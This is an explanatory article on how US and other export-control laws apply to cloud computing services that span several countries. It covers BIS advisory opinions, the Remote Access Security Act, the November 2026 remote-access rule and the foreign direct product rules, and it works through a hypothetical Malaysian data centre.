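# Which state's export law governs a cloud service spanning several jurisdictions

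## Why can several states' export laws apply to one cloud service?

An export control is a law that forbids sending certain goods, software or technology abroad without a government's permission. States apply these controls to weapons and to dual-use items, which have both civil and military uses, such as advanced computer chips. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of these chips under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

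Cloud computing means renting computing power over a network. The customer uses the machines by remote access, often from another country, without taking possession of them. One cloud service can combine chips from one country, a data center in a second, a seller from a third and a customer from a fourth. Each of these states may have a reason to apply its own export law, and international law has no rule for choosing among them.

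### What a licence does

A licence is the government's permission for a particular export. Before shipping, the exporter submits an application describing the item, destination, recipient and planned use. Officials then decide under a review policy. Some policies presume denial unless the applicant can overcome that presumption, while others leave each case open. The policy can change while the licence requirement stays the same. In January 2026, for example, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips bound for China and Macau.

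Licences also carry conditions. Under the same rule, published in the Federal Register, shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the volume of that chip shipped to customers for use in the United States. The recipient must also screen its own customers to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. An export licence for chips can therefore regulate the cloud business that the buyer later runs on them.

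US law requires licences for some transfers that happen entirely outside the United States. A reexport is a shipment from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer is a change of end use or end user within one foreign country. Both can need a US licence if the item is "subject to the EAR" (Export Administration Regulations), meaning that the United States claims export jurisdiction over it, wherever it is. Some licence requirements depend on the destination country. Others, called end-use controls, depend on what the item will do or for whom.

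### Who takes part in a cloud service

Most AI developers rent computers from cloud companies. Training a large model takes so much computing that most developers cannot practically build and maintain their own data centres, according to *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023).

A chain of firms is involved in renting out computing time. A company such as Nvidia designs the chip, and a manufacturer, usually in Taiwan, makes it. A company buys and owns the finished servers. A data centre operator supplies the building, power and cooling. The provider sells computing time to customers, sometimes through a reseller that buys capacity in bulk and resells it under its own name. One company can fill several of these roles. Microsoft, for example, builds data centres and sells the cloud service that runs in them. A small provider may put its servers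 in someone else's building, or own no servers at all.

Even the question of whose data centre it is can be hard to answer consistently. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, catalogued 775 data centre projects outside the United States. They counted a company as an operator if it ran the facility or provided cloud services there, but not if it supplied only money or hardware. A lawyer would often need to separate running the facility from providing cloud services, because an export law may put a duty on the owner of the chips and none on the landlord.

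What the customer rents also matters. In infrastructure as a service, the most basic kind, the customer rents bare machines, real or virtual, and installs its own software. It can train its own model on them, and the provider may know little beyond how many machines are running and for how long. In software as a service, the customer uses a program that the provider runs. Access to a finished AI model is a special case of this. The customer sends a question or a document and gets back the model's output, but does not control the chips and often does not know which country they are in. Renting bare machines gives a customer most of what owning the chips would, and much more than buying a model's output does. Some providers also let customers adjust a model with their own data, which falls somewhere between the two.

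### Why no court picks one governing law

Several states' export laws can apply to one cloud service because each state's export control agency considers only whether its own law covers the transaction. If US law covers it, BIS applies that law even where Malaysia's law might fit the facts better. A licence from one government does not count as a licence from the other, so a provider covered by both laws has to satisfy both. In a contract dispute, such as one over an unpaid bill, a court decides mainly under one country's law, usually the one the parties named in the contract. Export law is public law, which concerns what a state forbids or permits, and private parties cannot agree to replace it with another state's rules.

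That duty can be hard to enforce. International lawyers distinguish a state's power to make rules, which can cover conduct abroad, from its power to enforce them, which ends at its own border unless another state consents. US officials may write a rule about servers in Malaysia, but they cannot go in and switch the servers off, as the Malaysian police can. Richardson and colleagues likewise note that several governments may claim jurisdiction over one data centre, but that whether a claim gives a government control depends on its enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing international agreements.

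A state without power over the building can still act indirectly, by fining a company that has assets in its territory or refusing to let it buy more chips. It can also put pressure on the host state. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a US rule of November 2026, mentions import restrictions and new chip licence requirements as possible consequences for countries that tolerate evasion. A provider that must keep buying new hardware may well worry more about the threat of losing supply than about a local inspection.

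International law accepts several bases of jurisdiction, or grounds on which a state may make rules. Under the territorial principle, a state may regulate what happens on its territory. Under the nationality principle, it may regulate its own citizens and companies, even when they act abroad. The protective principle allows it to regulate foreigners' conduct abroad that threatens its security or other basic state interests. The effects principle allows it to regulate conduct abroad that has substantial effects on its territory. Richardson and colleagues, who draw on the *Restatement (Fourth)*, an American summary of foreign relations law, treat this as part of the territorial principle. Two states can each have a good basis for regulating the same act, and no settled ranking determines which of them a company should obey.

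### The four connecting factors

The bases of jurisdiction are general, but an export rule needs a specific fact that links the transaction to a state's law. For cloud services, there are four such connecting factors.

The most familiar basis for applying a state's law is **the data centre's site**. The state where the building stands, the host state, can claim jurisdiction under the territorial principle and has the practical power to enforce its law. The site also matters to the state the chips come from, because export licences have traditionally depended on where the goods are going.

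**The provider's nationality** can give a state jurisdiction under the nationality principle, which governments already use outside export law. Richardson and colleagues note that the United States and China both have laws that compel their companies to comply with government requests for data wherever it is stored. The American companies Amazon, Microsoft and Google lead the market for rented infrastructure, followed by China's Alibaba and Tencent, so the United States and China have the most to gain from this factor.

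**The chips' origin** fits the accepted bases for jurisdiction less well. A company has a nationality, but it is much less clear that a chip does, and a chip in Malaysia is no longer on US territory. A state that regulates by origin has to justify its jurisdiction by its own security or by effects within its territory, and other states dispute how far those justifications extend. In practice, origin could still give the United States a very wide reach. Nvidia supplies the chips for 45 percent of the national AI infrastructure projects tracked in *The Rise of Sovereign AI* (2026), a survey by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Many of those projects are meant to reduce dependence on foreigners.

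**The customer's location and ownership** may involve different countries. A company may have its registered office in one country, its parent in another and its staff in a third. US chip rules give great weight to the parent. A licence requirement dating from November 2023 covers subsidiaries of companies headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China, even when the subsidiaries operate elsewhere. BIS confirmed this in guidance of 31 May 2026, which Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) summarises.

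A state can change which factor it uses, or use several at once, and the choice can reverse the result. In 2023 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, worked through the case of a Chinese provider with a data centre in Virginia. US export controls did not stop that provider from buying the restricted chips, because nobody was shipping them to China. A rule based on the owner's nationality would have blocked the purchase. Later in 2023 the United States added ownership to its rules for chip shipments abroad. Since 19 November 2026, the parent company's headquarters can also matter when a customer only rents access to the chips, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

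### How often the factors lead to different states

Overlapping claims matter in practice because the site, the provider and the chips often come from different countries. *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) provides the best evidence of this. It examines which countries control the computing power behind AI at three levels: whose territory the data centres are on, which country's companies own them, and which country's companies supply the chips. These are three of the four connecting factors, although the paper is about national dependence, not export law.

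Researchers looked at nine public cloud providers with about 70 percent of the world market: Amazon, Google and Microsoft from the United States, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent from China, and Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud from Europe. They checked the providers' customer websites to see what computing power each one offered and where, as of the end of 2024, according to a 2025 New York Times article by Adam Satariano and Paul Mozur, reprinted in the NZ Herald. They counted cloud regions, which are clusters of large, interconnected data centres. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that they found 225 regions, 132 of which had AI chips. Those 132 were in 33 countries (32 according to the Times article), and only 24 countries had chips suitable for training models.

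The United States has a much larger role in AI computing as an operator and chip supplier than as a host. It hosted 26 of the 132 AI regions, or one in five, but American companies operated 87 of them, or two in three. Chinese companies operated 39 and European companies six. Most of the chips came from the American company Nvidia, regardless of who ran them. Only the United States and China had AI chips from domestic suppliers, according to Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*, a chart based on the study.

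By the figures in the NZ Herald reprint, the provider and the site belonged to different states in at least 82 of 132 AI regions, or about 62 percent. American companies ran 63 regions outside the United States, and Chinese companies ran 19 outside China. In 16 of those 19, the chips were Nvidia's, which the companies had been able to buy before US restrictions. Those 16 regions combined a Chinese provider, American chips and a site outside China, whoever the customer was.

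These numbers count locations and are of little use for estimating how many chips each one has. The OECD, which has continued this line of research, warns in *AI compute* that a chip's presence in a provider's catalogue shows that customers can rent it there, but not how many the provider has installed. A region with a few hundred chips counts the same as one with a hundred thousand. The census also leaves out private clusters and smaller cloud companies, and it is now two years old in a fast-growing industry.

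Richardson and colleagues come closer to measuring quantity by weighting each project by its investment value. American companies operated 18 percent of the projects in their dataset but 48 percent of the value, and 56 percent of the value among projects with reported AI uses. This strengthens the case that the provider of a large facility is often from a different state than the one where the facility is located. But the dataset mixes existing and planned projects, stops in the third quarter of 2024, and has no identified operator for 53 percent of the projects, so the exact shares are not very reliable. Neither dataset covers customers, and we cannot tell from public counts of data centres how often a tenant's ownership adds yet another state.

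### A running example

A hypothetical case can be used to test each law in turn. A Singaporean provider owns 1,000 chips in the class of Nvidia's H100, which the OECD places in its top tier, for chips that can both train and run models. An American company designed the chips, a Taiwanese company made them, and they are in a data centre in Malaysia. The Singapore subsidiary of a Shanghai company rents them, and its engineers log in from China.

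| Connecting factor | Fact in the example | Jurisdiction |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre's site | Building in Malaysia | Malaysia |
| Provider's nationality | Singapore company, which also owns the chips | Singapore |
| Chips' origin | American design, Taiwanese manufacture | United States, Taiwan |
| Customer's location or ownership | Singapore subsidiary, Shanghai parent, engineers in China | Singapore, China |

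The setting is realistic, because Chinese and American companies have been building data centres in Singapore and Malaysia to serve customers across Asia. CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* (2026) describes the US restrictions of November 2026 as a move to close a loophole that Chinese firms were using. The provider and the subsidiary might well agree that English law governs their contract. That would help to settle who pays when the servers fail, but it would not affect whether any of the five jurisdictions in the table requires a licence.

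## Is renting out computing power an export?

Under US law, renting out computing power is not in itself an export, because the EAR defines exports mostly in terms of things that move. BIS took this position in 2009, and its November 2026 rule on remote access largely works around it by controlling the chips that a provider buys.

### What the definition covers

In the August 2026 text of BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the main kind of export is an actual shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States. The item can be a physical good, software or "technology", which in export law means the information needed to develop, make or use a product. A company that emails controlled chip designs from Texas to Germany has exported them.

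An export can happen inside one office. If a company in California shows controlled designs or source code to a foreign engineer, it makes a "deemed export" to the country where the engineer most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. Because the rule is meant to control what the engineer learns, it covers source code, which a programmer can read, but not object code, the compiled version that a machine runs.

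Renting out computing power fits neither description. In the running example, the Singaporean provider ships nothing when its customer's engineers in China start a training run on the servers in Malaysia. The engineers send data to the servers and get results back. They use 1,000 advanced chips, but they do not receive a chip or learn how to make one. But if the provider also sends them a controlled program or an unpublished technical manual for operating the machines, and that item is subject to the EAR, sending it from Singapore to China is a reexport.

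For spacecraft, the definition of an export includes transferring registration, control or ownership to a foreigner, so a satellite can be exported without moving. BIS could have written a similar clause for computers but has not.

The EAR's definition of an in-country transfer comes closer to covering a rental, because a change of end user is enough, even if the item stays where it is. If a cloud customer counted as the end user of the chips, every new rental in Malaysia might be a transfer. BIS did not take that view in its opinions on cloud computing. According to Morrison Foerster, however, the November rule treats some changes in a data centre's customers as transfers of the chips.

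Another provision, on software licence keys, would be a weak basis for treating every cloud login as the export of a chip. In its present form, which dates from December 2024, it requires the same authorisation for a software key that lets someone use hardware as for the hardware itself. A lawyer might try to stretch this to cloud logins because they also let someone use hardware, but the section does not mention cloud accounts.

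### What BIS told cloud providers

An advisory opinion is BIS's written answer to someone who asks how the rules apply to particular facts. Three of them, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, have shaped the treatment of cloud services. The regulations themselves did not directly discuss cloud computing, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2013) noted.

The first opinion answered a request that BIS received in October 2008 about companies that let customers store data or run programs on the companies' computers over the internet, without seeing which programs the customers ran. BIS (2009) replied on 13 January 2009 that providing computing capacity is a service and is not subject to the EAR, because the provider does not ship or transmit any commodity, software or technology to the user. Software that the provider sends to make the service work, and technical help such as instructions and consulting,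 can still be exports unless they are publicly available. This qualification matters more for AI than for the services of 2008, since a provider that helps a customer set up a large training run may be passing on technology as well as renting out machines. Even then, the provider needs a licence only if another part of the EAR requires one for that technology and recipient.

The request also raised the question of who exports the results when a foreign customer downloads them from an American server. BIS reasoned that the customer gets the main benefit, so the provider is not the exporter unless it acts as the customer's agent. But the EAR define an exporter as a person in the United States, and BIS accepted that the foreign customer could not be the exporter either. Taken literally, this means that nobody is the exporter. Nixon Peabody (2011), another law firm, told clients that BIS had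 put the burden of compliance on the cloud user, not the provider.

BIS added that a provider need not ask about its customers' nationality. A separate rule required American providers to get a licence if they knew that their service would directly assist certain work on missiles or on chemical or biological weapons, because US controls on such help also cover services. Even for missile work, the user's location mattered, not their nationality. BIS also warned that the Treasury Department's sanctions might require a separate licence to provide services to certain countries or people, so a provider allowed to serve a customer under export law could still break sanctions law.

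In 2009, BIS was already restricting remote access to some computers by attaching a condition to the hardware. The answer in its 2009 opinion that shows this gets little attention, but it matters for the later dispute over BIS's powers. At the time, companies could export some powerful computers without an individual licence, on condition that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria did not use them, in person or remotely. BIS said that this condition still applied when the buyer used the computer to provide a cloud service, even though the service itself was outside the EAR. It made an exception for clouds that spread work over many machines, where nobody could tell which user was on which computer.

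The second opinion, dated 11 January 2011 and listed in BIS's *Advisory Opinions* as "Cloud Computing and Deemed Exports", dealt with a provider's foreign IT staff, who might be able to see customers' controlled files while maintaining the servers. BIS concluded that the provider did not need deemed export licences for them, since it was not the exporter of the customers' data. The opinion helped providers but did not settle the duties of a customer with controlled designs on the server. *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011), a lawyer's post on Export Law Blog, says that the reasoning fits awkwardly with normal export concepts and that BIS's second encounter with cloud computing again produced "no clear victor".

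BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) applied the 2009 reasoning to software that customers use online and never download. The foreign user sends data to the server and gets processed data back, so no software is exported, although technology may be. The case involved encryption software that some foreign governments could not receive without a licence. Under the opinion, those governments could use it on an American server without one. A company could also export the software to a private operator in most countries, and foreign governments could use it there without causing a reexport.

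This is the least intuitive of the three results. As Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* points out, someone who runs a program such as Photoshop on a remote server uses it just as if it were installed at home. Where the program runs should therefore make little difference if a control is meant to deny someone a capability. But it matters a great deal if the aim is to prevent the release of copies that can't be recalled, because a server's owner can cut off a remote user at any time. A provider that rents out chips can likewise end the rental at any time, but the customer still benefits from any model it has already trained and taken away.

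Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) credits BIS's 2014 opinion with letting online software grow quickly, without each customer interaction counting as a possible export. But the firm also stresses that BIS's opinions depend on their facts, mostly concern providers, and were never meant as a complete set of rules for the cloud. BIS warned in 2009 that different facts might lead to different obligations. A provider that designs a cluster for one known AI developer differs greatly from the provider in the 2008 request, which could not see what its customers were running.

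### Encrypted data

Customers had a different worry, because an American company that stores controlled designs on a foreign server has sent technology abroad, even if nobody there reads the file. BIS dealt with this in June 2016 by excluding some encrypted transfers from the definition of an export.

The exclusion has four conditions. The data must be unclassified. It must be encrypted end to end, meaning it stays encrypted from the sender to the intended recipient and no third party gets the means to decrypt it. The encryption must meet a US government standard or be at least equally effective. The company must not intentionally store the data in a Country Group D:5 country, though data that only passes through such a country over the internet does not count as stored there.

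A company can keep an encrypted backup of its chip designs in Malaysia without this counting as an export, but storing the backup in China would count as one. If the company knowingly gives the decryption key to someone who could not lawfully receive the designs, it needs the same kind of authorisation as for sending the designs themselves. Latham & Watkins note that such "access information" can include a password or even a file's location.

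The exclusion for encrypted data works better for storage than for computing, because a server normally has to decrypt data before it can calculate with it, and the company may then lose the exclusion. The exclusion also covers only software and technology. It doesn't affect whether the Shanghai company in the running example may use the chips, since mostly the customer's own data crosses the border in that case.

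### A different line in Japan

Other countries can divide cloud services differently. Japan controls the provision of listed technology, including programs, to people abroad, and its trade ministry reportedly distinguishes between storage and software offered online. A company would normally need no licence to store files on a foreign server for its own use, because it is not providing them to anyone. If it lets foreign customers run a controlled program over the internet, however, it is providing the program, even if they never download it.

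If that is right, Japan's approach to online software is close to the opposite of BIS's 2014 opinion. It is less clear how Japan would treat bare machines, where the customer brings the software and the provider supplies only the hardware. A company should check the ministry's current Japanese-language guidance before relying on the distinction.

### The Remote Access Security Act

In 2022, the United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China. Because of BIS's 2009 position, Chinese companies that could not buy the chips could generally still rent them in other countries, which nobody had much reason to consider when BIS adopted the position. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites reports that Chinese users could have remote access to computing power equal to 670,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. That would increase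 China's total supply of advanced AI computing by about 60 percent.

The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS control this directly by amending the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statutory basis for most BIS export rules. The text that the House debated, printed in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), defines remote access as a foreign person's use, through a network, of an item under US export jurisdiction from a different location. The use counts only if the Secretary of Commerce determines that it could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The definition includes reckless and negligent access, but the bill would not lower the standard of intent for criminal liability.

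The definition does not mention the provider's nationality or the server's location. In the running example, it would apply if the chips are subject to US jurisdiction, the engineers are foreign and not in the building, and the Secretary finds a serious risk. The bill would penalize both using the chips remotely and providing the access, so the Singaporean provider and its customer could each be liable.

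The bill lists remote access alongside exports, reexports and in-country transfers throughout the statute, as a separate activity that BIS may regulate, rather than adding it to the definition of an export. BIS must therefore issue regulations specifying which items and users need a licence before any requirement applies, as Latham & Watkins explain. If using a machine remotely were an export, existing licence requirements for exporting it could suddenly apply to millions of ordinary cloud users. The bill would require the Commerce Department to keep two congressional committees informed about planned regulations, but not to get their approval.

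The House passed the bill, H.R. 2683, on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. The debate beforehand was entirely friendly. Representative Baumgartner, a cosponsor, told the House that the definition covered people from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but the House text uses the term "a foreign person" and lists no countries. His description fits the Senate's bill, S. 3519, which Senators McCormick and Wyden had introduced in December 2025.

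The Senate's version is much narrower, as the accounts by IAPS and Latham & Watkins show:

| | House text (H.R. 2683) | Senate text (S. 3519) |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Anything under US export jurisdiction | Items on the Commerce Control List, the US list of controlled goods, software and technology |
| Users | Any foreign person | Governments, companies and people tied to China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran or North Korea |
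| Services | Any network connection, including cloud services | Infrastructure as a service |
| Risk | The Secretary of Commerce determines that the use could pose a serious risk | Gives examples, such as training AI models that could help with weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber operations or abusive surveillance |

The limit to infrastructure as a service could be easy to get around. Instead of renting bare machines, a Chinese company could train its model on a managed platform, where the provider runs more of the software. IAPS recommends including these platforms while keeping the Senate's narrower list of items. Including them seems sensible because the customer ends up with a trained model either way.

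The House text might also cover the use of finished AI models, which would be a much bigger step. According to IAPS, the Commerce Department sent a letter telling Anthropic, an American AI company, that it needed a licence to export its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to foreign nationals anywhere. The letter referred to sending or taking the models out of the country. It was unclear whether this included letting foreigners use the models online without giving them the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but Anthropic shut off access anyway. Under the reasoning of the 2014 opinion, online use would not have been an export of software. The House bill appears to give BIS power over such use, while the Senate bill, which is limited to infrastructure, would not change the current law on it.

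The legislation was awaiting action in the Senate Banking Committee on 20 March 2026, according to Latham & Watkins. Anyone relying on its status in December should check the congressional record, because the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 and bills that have not become law by then lapse, however large their majority in the House. The House passed an earlier version in September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate, and Representative Lawler had to reintroduce the bill in April 2025. If this version also lapses, supporters will need a new bill and new votes in both chambers.

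### Did BIS need a new law?

Supporters of the Act disagree, at least in their wording, about whether existing law gives BIS no authority over remote access or is merely unclear. Senator McCormick said that BIS "has no authority to require a license" when foreigners train AI models on advanced chips remotely. Representative Amo told the House only that the law did not explicitly cover remote access. Representative Moolenaar, who chairs the House's select committee on China, said that the bill would make it clear that export control law covers cloud computing.

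The case that BIS needs the Act begins with the wording of the 2018 statute. In explaining the legal basis for a chip rule, BIS (2025) wrote that section 1753 authorises it to regulate exports, reexports and in-country transfers. Remote use is not on that list. BIS also told the industry for years that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity, and companies built data centres and signed contracts on that understanding. If BIS now tried to punish a provider just for renting out machines, the provider's lawyers would cite the agency's own 2009 opinion against it. New legislation would remove most of that risk.

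The opposing case has to be assembled from BIS's own texts. The 2009 opinion interprets the EAR, which BIS wrote and can change. It does not decide how much power Congress granted. The introduction to Part 734 of the EAR, which defines an export, makes a similar distinction. It says that the part does not define the scope of the legal authority to regulate exports, only how far the EAR use it. An agency does not lose the power to regulate something by choosing not to. BIS has also restricted remote use by attaching conditions to hardware, both in the rule behind the 2009 opinion and in its January 2026 policy for chips going to China.

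These arguments are partly about different powers. BIS has a strong claim to the power to refuse or condition a shipment of chips because of who will use them remotely, since the shipment is plainly an export or reexport. Its claim to license the remote use itself is much weaker. The difference matters most when there is no shipment. If the Shanghai company rented chips in Virginia instead of Malaysia, the chips would never have left the United States, so nobody would have exported or reexported them. Nor would the rental be an in-country transfer, which can happen only in a foreign country. The Act would give BIS power over that rental. Without the Act, BIS would need either a bold new reading of "export" or some other legal basis.

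BIS took the safer route in November 2026 with a new section 744.24, which requires licences for exports, reexports and in-country transfers of chips, depending on the customers that a data centre will serve. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. The law firm Wiley Rein wrote in its alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the rule substantially narrows the old exemption for cloud services but does not entirely overturn it. Moolenaar welcomed the rule, saying it closed loopholes that China had used for years (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026).

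That praise goes a little too far if it means the Act no longer matters. The rule is strongest against providers that still need to buy, move or reassign chips. Its legal basis is less certain for machines that were already running. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's statements about the legal status of earlier data centre deployments "contestable". BIS's power over the rental of the servers in Malaysia depends on whether US law still applies to the chips inside them.

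## How does US law follow a chip into another country?

US export law follows a chip abroad because the EAR apply to the item, whoever holds it. A Singaporean company that has never dealt with an American firm may still need a licence from BIS to sell its servers to a buyer in Malaysia. It needs one only if the chips are subject to the EAR. American-made goods always are, but most AI chips are made outside the United States. US jurisdiction over those chips depends mainly on provisions called foreign direct product rules.

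### What brings a chip under the EAR

Under BIS's August 2026 text of section 734.3, every item in the United States is subject to the EAR, including items in transit between two foreign countries. Every item of US origin is also subject to the EAR, wherever it is. For example, a server made in Texas is still subject to the EAR in Malaysia after ten years and three changes of owner.

These two grounds don't cover most AI chips. An Nvidia chip made in Taiwan can be shipped to Malaysia without entering the United States. BIS treats such a chip as foreign-produced, regardless of who designed it. It can claim jurisdiction only if the chip contains controlled American content or was produced with American technology.

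BIS can require a licence for an item that is subject to the EAR, but often doesn't. Most low-tech consumer goods, for example, are subject to the EAR but don't need a licence (Voetelink 2023, *The Extraterritorial Reach of US Export Control Law*). Foreign-made goods that come under the EAR because of American technology don't always need one either. The requirement still depends on the item's classification, destination, end user and end use, according to *Export Control Rules on Foreign-Made Goods to Be Amended*, a summary of changes made in 2022 by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

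### American parts in a foreign product

Under the de minimis rule, a foreign-made item comes under the EAR if controlled US content makes up more than a set share of its value. That share is generally 25 percent, or 10 percent for a few destinations such as Iran and Cuba, according to AEB's *EAR99, CCL, ECCN, and more*, a guide from a trade software company. An American part counts as controlled only if sending it from the United States to the finished product's destination would require a licence.

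Suppose a factory in Mexico builds a server worth $100,000, using American-made parts worth $30,000. If those parts would need a licence for the buyer's country, the controlled content is 30 percent and the server is subject to the EAR. If they would not, the controlled content is zero. The same server can therefore be under US jurisdiction when shipped to one country but not when shipped to another. When BIS adds a licence requirement for a country, more foreign-made goods bound for that country can cross the threshold, even though their contents have not changed.

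For some American content there is no minimum share. Examples from Voetelink include certain encryption technology and some former military goods. Since 19 November 2026, companies also cannot use the de minimis rule to avoid the new licence requirement for data centres that serve certain foreign customers (section 744.24). Morrison Foerster calls this a "see-through" provision because US-origin chips stay covered even when built into a foreign machine.

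For hardware, the de minimis calculation includes American components and bundled software, but not the know-how used to make the product. A Taiwanese-made chip may contain no American parts, even if Americans designed it and the factory used American machines. The foreign direct product rules fill this gap.

### The two tests in a foreign direct product rule

Each foreign direct product rule, set out by BIS in section 734.9, brings a foreign-made item under the EAR only if the item passes two tests. One, the "product scope", concerns how the item was made and usually also what kind of item it is. The other concerns where the item is going, who will receive it or what they will do with it. An item that fails either test under one rule might still fall under another.

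There are two ways to pass the production part of the product test:

- The item is the "direct product" of specified American technology or software. The Code of Federal Regulations (2001) defined this as the immediate product of using the technology or software. A chip made from controlled American design information is the usual example.
- The item comes from a plant that is itself a direct product of such technology or software, or from a plant with a "major component" that is. A major component is equipment essential to production, including testing equipment.

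The plant route is very broad. A chip factory uses hundreds of machines, and one essential machine based on the specified American technology can be enough for US law to cover a chip made there, even if the machine does not come from the United States and the chip's designer has no American connection.

Under the destination test, US jurisdiction over a Korean company's component may depend on whether it ends up in Japan or Russia, which the company may not know. The EAR include a model certificate for this situation, reproduced on CustomsMobile, a website that republishes the regulations. In it, the supplier attests that its items "are subject to the EAR if future transactions" fall within the scope of a named rule. Under most of these rules, a later sale can therefore bring an item under US jurisdiction.

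### The rules that matter for data centres

The advanced computing rule, section 734.9(h), is the most important one for cloud services. It covers foreign-made chips that meet the performance thresholds in Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 3A090 on the Commerce Control List, and computers containing such chips, which fall under ECCN 4A090. The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800, above the main threshold of 4,800 that BIS set in October 2023.

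An advanced chip now meets this rule's destination test wherever it goes. Before January 2025, the test mainly covered countries in Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, and companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, wherever they operated. That month, BIS extended the test worldwide in the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which also introduced a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, which, according to Morrison Foerster, left companies unsure which parts still applied. The November 2026 rule formally rescinded most of it but kept the worldwide scope of section 734.9(h), which the firm calls "a major development".

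The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave up the worldwide licence requirement but kept worldwide jurisdiction. An H100 made in Taiwan and bound for Germany is subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), but its destination does not trigger a licence requirement. The same chip bound for Malaysia needs a licence, because the November rule added Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the countries in Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. In those five countries, buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the seller reports the transaction. According to BIS, the Secretary of Commerce can designate more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Because jurisdiction is already worldwide, a designation can take effect without changing the foreign direct product rule.

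The supercomputer rule, section 734.9(i), covers a wider range of goods but a much narrower set of uses. It applies to a foreign-made item, whether or not it is an advanced chip, if the item is the product of specified American technology, software or equipment and the company knows it will help to build, run or repair a supercomputer in certain places. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) traces the rule to October 2022, when it applied to China. A year later, the bureau extended it to Macau and the rest of Group D:5. The EAR define a supercomputer as a system that can reach 100 petaflops (100 million billion calculations per second) at 64-bit precision, or 200 at 32-bit precision, within 41,600 cubic feet. The rule depends on where the supercomputer is, so it would not apply to a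 data centre in Malaysia even if every customer were Chinese.

The Entity List rule, section 734.9(e), depends more on the companies involved than on the place. The Entity List names foreign companies and people that BIS considers a risk to US security or foreign policy. Some entries carry a footnote that extends US jurisdiction to more foreign-made goods. Footnote 1 began with Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. The Export Compliance Training Institute's *Understanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule* explains that footnote 4 is for organisations that BIS links to advanced computing or weapons of mass destruction. Footnote 5 concerns chipmaking. The rule applies if a company knows that a footnoted organisation is a buyer, recipient or end user of the item, or that the item will go into something the organisation makes or orders.

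If the Shanghai company in the running example had a footnote 4 designation and bought servers in Malaysia, the Entity List rule would apply to the purchase. It is less clear whether the rule would apply if the company rented the servers. BIS's opinions on cloud computing treated a rental as a service, so the company would not obviously be a party to a transaction in the chips themselves.

The first foreign direct product rule dates from 1959 and reflected Cold War policy. For decades these rules dealt with sensitive goods. According to Voetelink, the 2020 rule against Huawei was the first to target a specific business and to cover less sensitive items. In February 2022, BIS moved all of the rules into section 734.9 because they determine whether an item falls under the EAR (Federal Register, 2022). Three weeks later, less than a day after Russian forces crossed into Ukraine, it announced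 rules for Russia and Belarus. In October 2022 it added the advanced computing and supercomputer rules and expanded the Entity List rule. It added a rule for Iran in February 2023, because Iran was supplying drones to Russia, and rules for chipmaking equipment and footnote 5 of the Entity List in December 2024. In January 2025 it removed the geographical limit from the advanced computing rule. Some of the newer rules exempt partner countries, but the basic method has grown from a Cold War measure into one of BIS's main ways of controlling the chip industry.

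### Two chips compared

Suppose two chips are going to the Malaysian data centre in the running example. Both perform about as well as an H100. An American company designed one of them in California, and a Taiwanese factory made it. A Chinese company designed the other without American technology, and a factory outside China made it with American equipment. Neither chip has been to the United States.

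| Test | Californian design, Taiwanese manufacture | Chinese design, US equipment abroad |
|---|---|---|
| In the United States or of US origin | Fails | Fails |
| Enough controlled US content | Probably fails | Probably fails |
| Advanced computing rule: production | Passes through the design and usually the equipment | Passes through the equipment |
| Advanced computing rule: performance | Passes | Passes |
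| Advanced computing rule: destination | Passes, as any country would | Passes, as any country would |
| Supercomputer rule: end use | Fails, because the site is in Malaysia | Fails, because the site is in Malaysia |
| Entity List rule: end user | Fails, unless a footnoted company takes part | Passes if the designer has a relevant footnote and takes part |

Both chips are subject to the EAR, and since 19 November 2026 both need a licence to go to the Singaporean provider in Malaysia. For the Chinese design, a Chinese company, a foreign factory and a Singaporean buyer may all need to consider US law because of a machine on the production line. The legality of such broad jurisdiction under international law is disputed, but Voetelink argues that national security can in principle justify it.

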